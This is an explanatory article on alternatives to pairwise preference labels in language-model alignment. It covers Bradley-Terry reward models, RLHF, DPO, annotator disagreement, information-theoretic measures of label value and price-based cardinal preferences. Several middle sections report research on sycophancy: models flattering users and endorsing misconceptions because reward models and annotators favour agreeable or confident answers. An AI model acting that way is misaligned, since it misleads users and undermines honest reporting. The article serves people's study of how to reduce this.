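# Alternatives to pairwise preference labels as training data for aligning AI systems

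## What a pairwise preference label is and what it leaves out

A pairwise preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt an annotator judged better. The annotator is usually a person and sometimes another model. Since about 2020, developers of language models have relied on these labels for much of their alignment training, which turns a model that predicts text well into one that behaves as people want.

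Other kinds of data can serve the same purpose. A program can test whether code runs correctly. A reader can write down what is wrong with an answer, or judge whether acting on it would hurt someone outside the conversation. A dataset can record annotators' disagreements instead of keeping only the majority vote. Each of these provides information that a pairwise comparison leaves out, but takes effort to collect. Following one comparison through training is the easiest way to see what it leaves out.

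### From one click to a trained model

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues whatever document it is given, good or bad. The usual next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers that people have written to prompts, still by predicting the next token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and collected example answers for some 13,000 prompts.

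*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the imitation objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym, and that it trains the model to copy every example, including the weak ones. Developers therefore add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability.

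Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so the score has to come from people, who provide it by comparing answers. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant for a letter telling a tenant to leave. Answer A is warm and fluent but gets the legal notice period wrong, while answer B is stiff but correct. The annotator, who has no reason to look up tenancy law, chooses A. The dataset gains one row containing the prompt, the two letters, and a mark showing that A was chosen.

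The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption much older than language models, links such clicks to scores. It gives every answer a hidden score *r* and supposes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores, through the logistic function:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

With no gap the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

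A second model, the reward model, learns to produce these scores. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from the fine-tuned language model by removing the final layer, which picks tokens, and having the network output a single number. For each click, training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

where σ is the logistic function above. If the reward model already scores letter A one point above letter B, it gave the click a 73% chance, and the loss is 0.31. If it scored B one point higher, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is about 2.7 times as strong. Over many thousands of clicks the scores settle where they best predict what annotators choose.

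Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine answers at once to get more comparisons from each task. Each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs, and the dataset covered some 33,000 prompts. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt as a group.

Then comes the policy update. The policy answers a prompt *x* with some text *y*, and receives

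$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first term is the reward model's score. The second is a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model that the policy started as, based on how probable the answer is under each. If the policy has become ten times as likely to write letter A, and β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.23, and the score must rise by more than that to make the shift worthwhile. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to raise the total. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where the scores are more likely to be right. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

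Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on clicks, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning stage. It replaces the score *r* in the Bradley-Terry loss with β times the log ratio in the formula above, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. Each click then directly raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. DPO uses the same data as the reward-model method, so it lacks the same information. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, describe the now-standard sequence as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and a preference stage using either method, to which some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

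### Why comparisons became the standard

Comparing texts is easier than writing them. Most people can tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either, and Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, gives this as one of the main intuitions for why RLHF works. Comparisons also don't require annotators to share a rating scale. One annotator's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3, but both can say which answer they prefer. Stiennon and colleagues chose comparisons over numerical ratings for their summaries, and training on relative orderings remains common.

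In InstructGPT's evaluations, annotators preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

There is some evidence in favour of ratings, though. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) cites earlier work in which annotators agreed most when they saw several outputs side by side and then gave each an absolute score. Both formats also rest on the assumptions that people have preferences, that a single quantity can measure them, and that increasing this quantity means better behaviour. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces these assumptions back through economics and control theory. The last one often roughly held in control engineering, where a task such as saving energy has a definite notion of success, but conversation has no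 such notion.

The annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%. On the crude assumption that every annotator has the same chance of picking the better answer in every pair, 72.6% agreement corresponds to picking it about 84% of the time. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, and annotators agreed with researchers on 77%. These figures are from 2020 and 2022 and come from small, carefully managed teams. Ouyang and colleagues called the InstructGPT rates quite high given how hard the task was, which is fair, but more than a quarter of the judgments would still have gone the other way with a different annotator.

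### What the row in the dataset does not contain

In the landlord's letter example, the row shows that A beat B but not why. The annotator may have liked the tone, the length, or a well-turned opening line. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) argues more generally that a reward model trained on bare choices can copy undesirable tendencies in them without anyone seeing what drives the score. If warm letters usually win, the model learns to reward warmth, whether or not the annotators were looking for it.

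The row also doesn't show how much better A was, though some interfaces collect this. According to Lambert, Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, then reduced the result to a binary choice for training. A Bradley-Terry reward model does produce score gaps of different sizes, but their size depends on how consistently annotators choose one answer over the other. An answer that is slightly but obviously better can therefore get a larger lead than one that is far better in a way few people notice. Knowing only the order of answers is also provably not enough to settle trade-offs.

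A pairwise label also leaves out whether the chosen answer is true or meets any minimum standard. The chosen answer is only the better of the two, and both may be wrong. The loss contains only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and no score means "acceptable". Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand, shifting the scores until the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

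An annotator could take truth into account when choosing. To find out how much annotators do this, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark 900 outputs for ten kinds of error and another group rate the same outputs for overall quality from 1 to 5. They then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors and misreadings of the source material lowered it much less. The crowdworkers gave scores rather than comparing outputs, but pairwise labels rest on the same sort of overall judgment, which gives too little weight to errors that take effort to check.

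The tenant does not appear in the row either, except as a name in the letter. An annotator choosing on the landlord's behalf may never consider the tenant, a third party who is affected by the answer but neither asked for it nor built the system. InstructGPT's development illustrates the problem. The team told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because it cared most about those. For a while, the team also asked annotators whether an output was potentially harmful, but it dropped the question because answering required too much guessing about how people would use the text.

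Last, the row doesn't record disagreement between annotators. Somebody who knows tenancy law would have chosen B, but the row doesn't show that. When several annotators judge the same pair, developers often keep only the majority verdict, so a two-to-one split looks the same as a unanimous vote. Even a single annotator may choose differently on another day.

### What annotators reward without meaning to

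A preference label doesn't record why the person chose one answer over the other, but researchers can look for reasons across many labels. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this with 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworker judgments collected by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated beliefs, and fitted a logistic model to predict the human choice from those descriptions. It predicted the choice correctly on 71.3% of unseen pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

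Agreement with the user's views was among the strongest predictors of which answer won, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, and in some variations of the analysis an authoritative tone mattered more than agreement. The finding still pointed to a plausible source of sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to flatter users and go along with their mistakes.

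The same team ran a more targeted test with 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 gave a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception a higher score than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human annotators also favoured the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These annotators did not hold the mistaken beliefs and had no internet access, so the test partly measured how hard it is to recognise a well-written falsehood.

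In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a model to grade how agreeable each answer was in three preference datasets. The model also graded whether the user's claim deserved agreement, since agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. In HH-RLHF, the chosen answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries and is meant to capture differing values. In all three datasets, the most common result was that the two answers were equally agreeable.

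Much of the margin came from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as correct factual claims. But when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. The bias therefore varies between comparison datasets, depending on who judges, on what prompts, and under what instructions.

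Whether such labels make models sycophantic is a separate question, and the older view that they do now looks somewhat weaker. The mechanism is fairly clear in theory. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives it within the Bradley-Terry model and notes that earlier evidence was mostly observational. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the result as depending on whether, among the answers the starting model already gives, those that endorse the user's view tend to earn more reward. If they do, optimisation pushes the policy towards them.

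The preference stage may add little sycophancy in practice. Yang and colleagues tested three open models at each stage of training on three sycophancy benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after the preference stage. The preference stage raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 checkpoints and found that giving up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from pretrained models but present in every later checkpoint. The two studies partly conflict, because Yang and colleagues found high rates of this behavior even in pretrained models. Neither study supports the view that comparisons alone cause sycophancy. Yang and colleagues tested small models, with 3 to 8 billion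 parameters, trained with DPO or a related method, so their result may not apply to large models trained against a reward model. Still, anyone who replaces comparisons with another kind of label to end sycophancy should first check the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning.

The evidence on confident style is more direct, because Hosking and colleagues manipulated the style. They used hidden instructions to make models answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then had crowdworkers mark the errors. Compared with the researchers' own careful check, the crowdworkers missed more factual errors in answers that sounded confident. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality, but the researchers acknowledge that causation could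 run either way, since good answers may simply sound more confident.

Public voting sites show related patterns. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people vote between anonymous answers, lists a preference for longer and more confident answers among the likely biases in its data. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 of the site's votes and found that bold text and a varied vocabulary correlated most consistently with winning. These are only correlations, and a varied vocabulary may well be part of a good answer.

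Pairwise votes can filter out very inaccurate answers, but they distinguish only weakly between a mostly right answer and a fully right one. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that an average user, offered two answers that differ only in accuracy, picks a fully accurate one over one that scores 7 out of 10 just 57% of the time, a gap of 0.28 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The user picks a 7 over a 3 in 73% of cases, a gap of about 1, and answers that score 0 almost never win.

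### What the annotator is there to do

These biases are errors only relative to some standard, and comparison data rarely comes with one. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers have been mixing up three different jobs that annotators can do. Annotators may extend the designers' own view to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may provide evidence about some fact, including what a community believes. Or they may have the authority to help decide how the system behaves because of whom they represent, whether or not the designers agree.

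The jobs call for different people and different questions, and they give disagreement a different meaning.

| Role of the judgment | Whom to recruit | A question that fits | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' view | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer better fits our policy? | Noise; the designers may overrule it |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Somebody is mistaken |
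| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Part of what the developer wants to measure |
| Authority to decide | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | A dispute for a fair procedure to settle |

InstructGPT mainly treated annotators as an extension of its researchers' judgment. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by agreement with their own rankings. On that reading, the 27% of judgments on which annotators differed are mistakes. If the annotators had instead represented the public, the same 27% would be a finding about the public, and screening out people who disagreed with the researchers would have defeated the purpose. For this reason, Coyne regards mixing extension and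 authority as flatly inconsistent. Evidence and authority can be combined, as in a jury, which people respect both for tending to get things right and for how its members were chosen.

Coyne advises splitting the judgment into parts and giving each to the people suited to make it. In the landlord's letter, the notice period is a question of fact for someone who knows the law. The tone is largely up to the developer. Reasonable people differ on how far an assistant should help one party to a dispute against another, and the public may have a claim to be heard on that question. An annotator who clicks A judges all three at once. If they are judged separately, the developer has to decide how much weight each gets when they conflict. Coyne concedes that this problem is unresolved, but notes that any pipeline with a single reward already sets such weights implicitly.

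## How to measure the information in a label

Clicks, ratings, written examples and test results all reduce uncertainty about what a good answer is, so they can be compared by how much they reduce it. Information theory measures that reduction in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads.

### The most a label can carry

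The entropy of a label measures how uncertain its value is before the annotator gives it. If the possible values have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A label's entropy is highest when all *n* possible values are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ *n* bits. A label cannot carry more information than its entropy, so counting the possible values in a format gives the most information a label in that format can carry.

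| Label | Possible values | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two answers | 2 | 1 |
| Better of two answers, with three degrees of strength | 6 | 2.6 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 7 | 2.8 |
| Ranking of four answers | 24 | 4.6 |
| Ranking of nine answers | 362,880 | 18.5 |

Right-or-wrong marks on each step of a ten-step solution could carry up to 10 bits. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) discusses other formats, including a stated price for the better answer. A price can take any value, so there is no fixed limit on the number of bits it can carry.

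A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise results but only 4.6 bits, because some results follow from others. An annotator who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. With nine answers, 36 pairwise results hold 18.5 bits. InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 rankings, each of four to nine answers, could hold at most 150,000 to 610,000 bits, or 19 to 76 kilobytes, which is far less than a typical phone photo.

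Real labels usually carry less information than the maximum because some values are much more common than others. If annotators give 80% of answers a 5 or a 6 on the seven-point scale and split the rest between 4 and 7, the entropy drops from 2.8 bits to about 1.7. If annotators compare a strong model's answers with a weak model's and prefer the strong model's 90% of the time, each choice has an entropy of 0.47 bits because the result is mostly predictable, even though the annotator does the same work.

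### Subtracting the noise

Entropy counts everything that varies in a label, including slips and passing moods. What a developer wants is the part of the variation that depends on the quality of the answers. Mutual information measures it:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here *Y* is the label and *X* is what the developer wants to learn, such as which of two answers is really better. The second term is the noise, the uncertainty about the label that remains once *X* is known.

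Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of the noise in a pairwise preference label. At the 73% agreement in the summarisation project, each annotator has a probability *q* of about 0.84 of picking the better answer, if errors are independent and equally likely on either side. This follows because two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73$$

When two answers are equally likely to be the better one, a label that is always right carries 1 bit of information about which is better. If the label is right only 84% of the time, the noise has an entropy of 0.64 bits, so the label carries about 0.36 bits.

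Small changes in agreement greatly affect how much information a label carries. The same calculation gives 0.15 bits at 60% agreement and 0.70 at 90%. Each additional vote on the same pair adds less information, so three votes on one pair carry 0.71 bits in total, while one vote on each of three unrelated pairs carries 1.09. A developer with a budget for a fixed number of votes therefore learns more from new pairs, unless the disagreement itself is of interest or each label has to be reliable.

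The figure of 0.36 bits can be too low or too high if its assumptions are wrong. It can be too low because pairs differ in difficulty. If annotators agreed on 96% of the easy half and guessed at random on the hard half, overall agreement would still be 73%, but the average label would carry 0.43 bits. Shared errors can make the figure too high. Two annotators who are both swayed by the warm tone of the landlord's letter agree perfectly, but neither label carries any information about the notice period. Agreement statistics cannot detect shared errors because they compare annotators only with one another.

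### Every kind of feedback as a choice

The calculation so far covers labels about a pair of answers. A written example answer is harder to place on the same scale because its writer had no list of options to choose from. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) solved this problem for robots that learn from people. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody spells out the set.

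In a comparison, the set contains the two behaviours being compared. In a demonstration, where a person shows the robot what to do, it contains everything the person could have shown. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen "off" over "do nothing". Someone who says "avoid the rug" has chosen that instruction over all the others they might have given. Each option also has to be translated into behaviour, which Jeon and colleagues call grounding and write as ψ. Switching off corresponds to whatever the robot had done so far, followed by standing still. The instruction corresponds to any path that misses the rug.

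The model then supposes that people tend to choose options that lead to better behaviour, with some randomness. If *r* gives each behaviour its reward and *C* is the set of options, the chance of choosing option *c* is

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

If an option fits many behaviours, the formula uses their average reward. The number β describes how reliable the person is, and is unrelated to the penalty weight β in RLHF and DPO. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. With two options and β = 1, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

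Since every kind of feedback now has a probability under each possible reward function, the learner can work out in advance how much it expects to gain from asking for each kind. Let *b(r)* be the learner's current belief, the probability it gives to each reward function. The expected information gain from feedback of kind *i* is

$$\text{Gain}_i = \mathbb{E}_{r,c}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(c \mid r, C_i)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r', C_i)\, b(r')}\right]$$

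The fraction is the probability of the response under the true reward function divided by the probability assigned to it beforehand. The mutual information between the response and the reward function is the average of the fraction's logarithm over all the responses the person might give.

In the landlord's letter example, suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a user cares mostly about warmth or mostly about correctness. A user who cares mostly about warmth would pick the warm, incorrect letter A 80% of the time, and one who cares mostly about correctness would pick it 20% of the time. Before seeing the label, the developer therefore gives A a 50% chance of being chosen. The expected gain is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. If B were instead both warmer and more correct than A, both types of user would choose B nearly every time. Annotators would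 agree almost perfectly, but the expected gain would be close to zero, so high agreement can mean that a label provides little information.

Jeon and colleagues compared demonstrations with comparisons in a simulation. A program had to learn how a simulated person valued the colours of cells in 25-by-25 grids, by asking either for a path from start to goal or for a choice between two paths. It asked ten questions, each time picking the one that would most shrink the set of reward functions still possible, a stand-in for the formula above. Then it planned paths on four grids it had not trained on. On average over 50 sets of values, demonstrations ruled out many reward functions at first but soon stopped helping, while each comparison ruled out fewer but comparisons eventually identified the values more precisely. A program that could use both did better than one limited to demonstrations,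 and reached that performance with fewer questions than one limited to comparisons.

Developers usually train language models in a similar order, fine-tuning on example answers before collecting comparisons. But the simulated person never made a mistake, and three numbers fully described what they valued.

### When the annotator is unreliable

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, dropped the assumption of perfect answers. They varied β in similar grid simulations and calculated how much information the best available question of each kind would provide. Demonstrations provided the most when the person was reliable, but comparisons provided the most when the person was unreliable, even though β was the same for both kinds of feedback.

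To explain the reversal, Ghosal and colleagues built a small artificial example in which comparisons carried more information below a β of about 1 and demonstrations carried more above it. The demonstrator chooses from a large set in which a few options clearly reveal what the person values and many others are acceptable but reveal little. A careless demonstrator often picks one of the less revealing options. A comparison can offer only two revealing options, so even a noisy answer is useful. But the learner has to know which two to offer. If the person might care about any of a hundred things, most comparisons will concern something they are indifferent to, and the advantage shrinks.

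When a tenancy lawyer writes a landlord's letter, the developer learns from every choice the lawyer makes, including the tone, the structure and the notice period. A contractor with no legal training may make many of these choices out of habit or haste, so that contractor's time is better spent choosing between two letters that differ in some respect the contractor can judge.

Reliability can also differ between kinds of feedback from the same person. In a small experiment with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues made demonstrations awkward by giving the grid slippery controls, while comparisons stayed easy. They estimated each person's β separately for each kind of feedback, using tasks where the right values were known. Using these estimates instead of assuming β = 1 improved what the program learned from demonstrations, but made little difference for comparisons because people answered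 them almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request.

Overestimating a person's reliability did more damage than underestimating it. If the estimate is too high, the learner treats each mistake as strong evidence about what the person wants, and after a bad choice the probability it assigns to the true explanation falls exponentially with the assumed β. An estimate that is too low only keeps the learner uncertain for longer, so Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side. A labelling project can do the equivalent of their calibration tasks by mixing in items with known answers. In the simulations, calibration helped when people were short-sighted but not when they were too optimistic about outcomes, because random noise is a poor description of over-optimism.

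### How few bits reinforcement learning uses

In reinforcement learning, a model may produce many thousands of words and receive a single number as its reward. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates how much information a model can absorb from such training. When a model learns to imitate text, every token provides some information, so the total grows with the length of the text. Learning from a reward instead provides roughly one bit per episode, or complete attempt at a task. For attempts thousands of tokens long, the article estimates that imitation provides about a thousand times as much information per token.

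One of the company's training runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, and rewarded attempts whose final answer was correct. At one bit per attempt, that makes 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. That makes 5.3 million attempts and at most 5.3 million bits, about two-thirds of a megabyte.

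Thinking Machines tested the idea with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The smallest standard version for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million trainable weights, nearly ten times the number of bits in the mathematics run. If the estimate is right, this should be more than enough capacity to store everything the model can learn from the rewards. In the experiments, the small version learned as well as a model with all its weights trained. But on large supervised datasets, small versions fell behind once they reached their capacity.

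A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the entropy of the reward is 0.08 bits, and at 0.1% it is 0.01. The reward is just as uninformative on problems that the model nearly always solves. Each attempt can also require thousands of tokens. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that an early version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a hard school mathematics competition, and a later version about 23,000. At best, the early version therefore generated about 12,000 tokens for each bit of information from the reward.

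Reinforcement learning often improves models quickly, even though by this measure it provides very little information. This is probably because the few bits it provides are about what the model needs to learn. A model that imitates a worked solution has to learn the writer's phrasing, layout and notation along with the mathematics, and nothing in the text marks which parts led to the right answer. A reward for correctness depends only on whether the answer is right. Over many attempts, the effects of features that go along with success add up, while the effects of other features tend to cancel out.

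Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give this explanation and demonstrate it in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They shrank LoRA to 13 trainable numbers, which take up 26 bytes, and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems. The model answered 76% of problems correctly before training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91%, while imitation of written solutions raised it to only 83%. With 120 trainable numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and imitation reached 84%.

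Three passes over the problems with four attempts each produced 90,000 rewards, but 26 bytes can store only 208 bits, so nearly all the information in the rewards was redundant for this purpose. Those 208 bits were enough for most of the improvement because the model could nearly do the task already. Morris and colleagues point out that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and that Llama models needed larger updates to make the same progress. A few hundred bits can select a way of working that a model already has, but they could not teach it a language or tenancy law. The comparison with imitation used solutions that the model had not written, and Morris and colleagues note that training on its own outputs might give different results.

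In preference-based training, a reward model can score millions of answers, but the scores contain no human judgment beyond what is in the annotators' labels. Everything else in the scores comes from the pretrained model that the reward model is built on. If the labels favour warm answers, scoring more answers will not reveal that the developer wanted correct notice periods.

### Measuring a real dataset

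Ceilings and simulations don't show how much extra information annotators actually provide when asked for more than a choice between two answers. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey posted in August, includes an attempt to measure this with data from NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how three to five annotators judged each of about 40,000 pairs of answers. Each annotator picked one of six options, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. Each annotation therefore contains a direction, a strength from 1 to 3, and a short text.

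The survey estimated mutual information by training logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict a target from part of an annotation. If adding the text improves predictions on unseen examples, the text carries information about the target, and the size of the improvement gives the amount in bits. A small language model converted each text into 384 numbers for the classifier to use. As a control, the survey shuffled the texts among annotators, which should destroy any real connection.

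The main target was the majority's choice for each pair. One annotator's click alone carried most of the information about that choice, and the strength score and the text added only a modest amount. When the target was instead the strength of the annotator's own preference, the text added 0.89 bits beyond the direction of the click, and the shuffled texts added nothing. Strength has three possible values and therefore at most 1.58 bits of entropy, so the text accounted for at least half of that entropy.

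The first result is weak evidence about the value of scores and text, because the target is itself a preference. The target is the majority's choice, and the click used to predict it is one of the clicks that determine it. If three annotators chose by tossing coins, any one of them would still match the majority 75% of the time, and the click would appear to carry 0.19 bits of information about a random choice. A text that explains why the chosen answer is factually wrong gets no credit, because truth is not part of the target.

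NVIDIA's data cleaning also makes the single click look more informative. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept only the three annotations that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. The remaining annotations have a weighted kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect, and the weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports values of only 0.27 for MultiPref, another preference dataset, and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. When annotators agree as closely as they do in the cleaned data, one click is nearly enough to tell which response the majority prefers, so scores and text add little information.

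The 0.89 bits about strength should also be adjusted downward, because annotators sometimes put their score into words. One annotator who had marked the first response as slightly better began the justification by writing that it was slightly better. A classifier can use the word "slightly" to predict the score without learning anything about the answers. The survey's breakdown is also odd, because the text added between 0.72 and 0.86 bits in each of the four subject areas, less than the 0.89 it added overall. The larger pooled sample may have helped the classifier. But one contractor supplied the annotators for the multilingual part and another supplied the rest, and Wang and colleagues found that the multilingual annotators gave milder judgments. Some of the pooled figure may therefore come from texts that reveal which group the annotator belonged to.

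This method may underestimate the information in written feedback, because a short list of numbers and a simple classifier cannot capture everything in a paragraph of criticism. The survey concludes that how informative a kind of feedback is depends on the objective, and its data support that conclusion better than they support any particular number of bits.

### Bits about what, and at what cost

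Before paying for any kind of label, a developer can ask how many bits of information it carries, what those bits are about, and how much they cost to collect. The developer needs to answer these questions together, because a number of bits means little without a statement of what they are about.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites a finding that annotators need about three times as long to write feedback as to make a comparison. In that time they could make three comparisons, which together provide about 1.1 bits at the noise level estimated above. A written comment on one pair provides at most one bit about which answer is better. Comments are worth the extra time when the developer wants to know something else, such as what to change.

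*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* estimates that an average user picks a fully accurate answer over a mostly accurate one only 57% of the time, so the user's vote carries 0.014 bits about which answer is fully accurate. An expert who picks correctly 95% of the time provides 0.71 bits, about as much as fifty votes on fifty different pairs. Paying the expert is therefore the better way to get information about accuracy, unless a check costs more than fifty times as much as a vote. The expert's opinion on whether a letter sounds friendly is worth no more than anyone else's.

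## Recording how much better one answer is

A pairwise preference label is the same whether the chosen answer fixes a dangerous mistake or a clumsy sentence. Developers can also record the size of the difference by asking annotators for a price or a rating, or by measuring something annotators do anyway, such as how long they take to choose.

### Why order alone cannot settle trade-offs

Training rarely improves every answer. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons through a standard DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. The model had improved on some prompts and got worse on others, and nothing in the data showed whether the improvements outweighed the declines.

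Whitfill and Slocum prove that this problem is general. If the data record only which answer is better, no algorithm can always find the model that a developer would most prefer among those available.

Suppose a developer compares two models on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which the developer values at 100, while model B has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but its improvements are worth only 0.4 in total. A second developer picks the same winner on every prompt but values the medical correction at only 0.3, perhaps because the product is a game. The first developer should choose A and the second should choose B, yet both produce the same three preference labels.

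The proof similarly uses two models, each better than the other on one prompt. Two people agree about which answer is better on every prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Both people produce the same comparison data, so any algorithm returns the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the two people would agree on those as well.

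The theorem shows that ordinal data cannot guarantee the right model, but such data can still lead to it much of the time. A developer can also supply some of the missing information directly, for instance by giving medical prompts more weight in training.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum borrowed a question from experimental economics to measure how much better annotators considered one answer than another. Annotators picked the better answer and then stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. For part of the dataset, annotators instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

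Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, created the CardinalPrefs dataset by making more than 25,000 of these judgments on answers from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's public preference data. They informally reported that naming a price made each label take about 6 to 10% longer.

Some people think in cents and others in hundreds of dollars, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's prices by their standard deviation. For a single annotator, this multiplies all the scores by the same number and doesn't change which model is best. Across several annotators, it assumes that differences in spread come from how people use money rather than from the pairs they saw. If one annotator saw only trivial pairs, the division makes those pairs count as much as another annotator's serious ones.

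The reward model then learns to reproduce the prices. If *w* is the price of moving from answer *y* to the better answer *y′*, training minimises

$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

Suppose the model scores the better answer 1 point higher. The loss widens this gap strongly if the price is 5 and narrows it if the price is 0.1. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would widen it by the same amount in both cases. Whitfill and Slocum also wrote a version of DPO with the price-based loss, which they call cardinal DPO (CDPO). They prove that the reward-model method always finds the most preferred model if every pair of answers has an accurate price and each extra dollar is worth as much to the annotator as the last.

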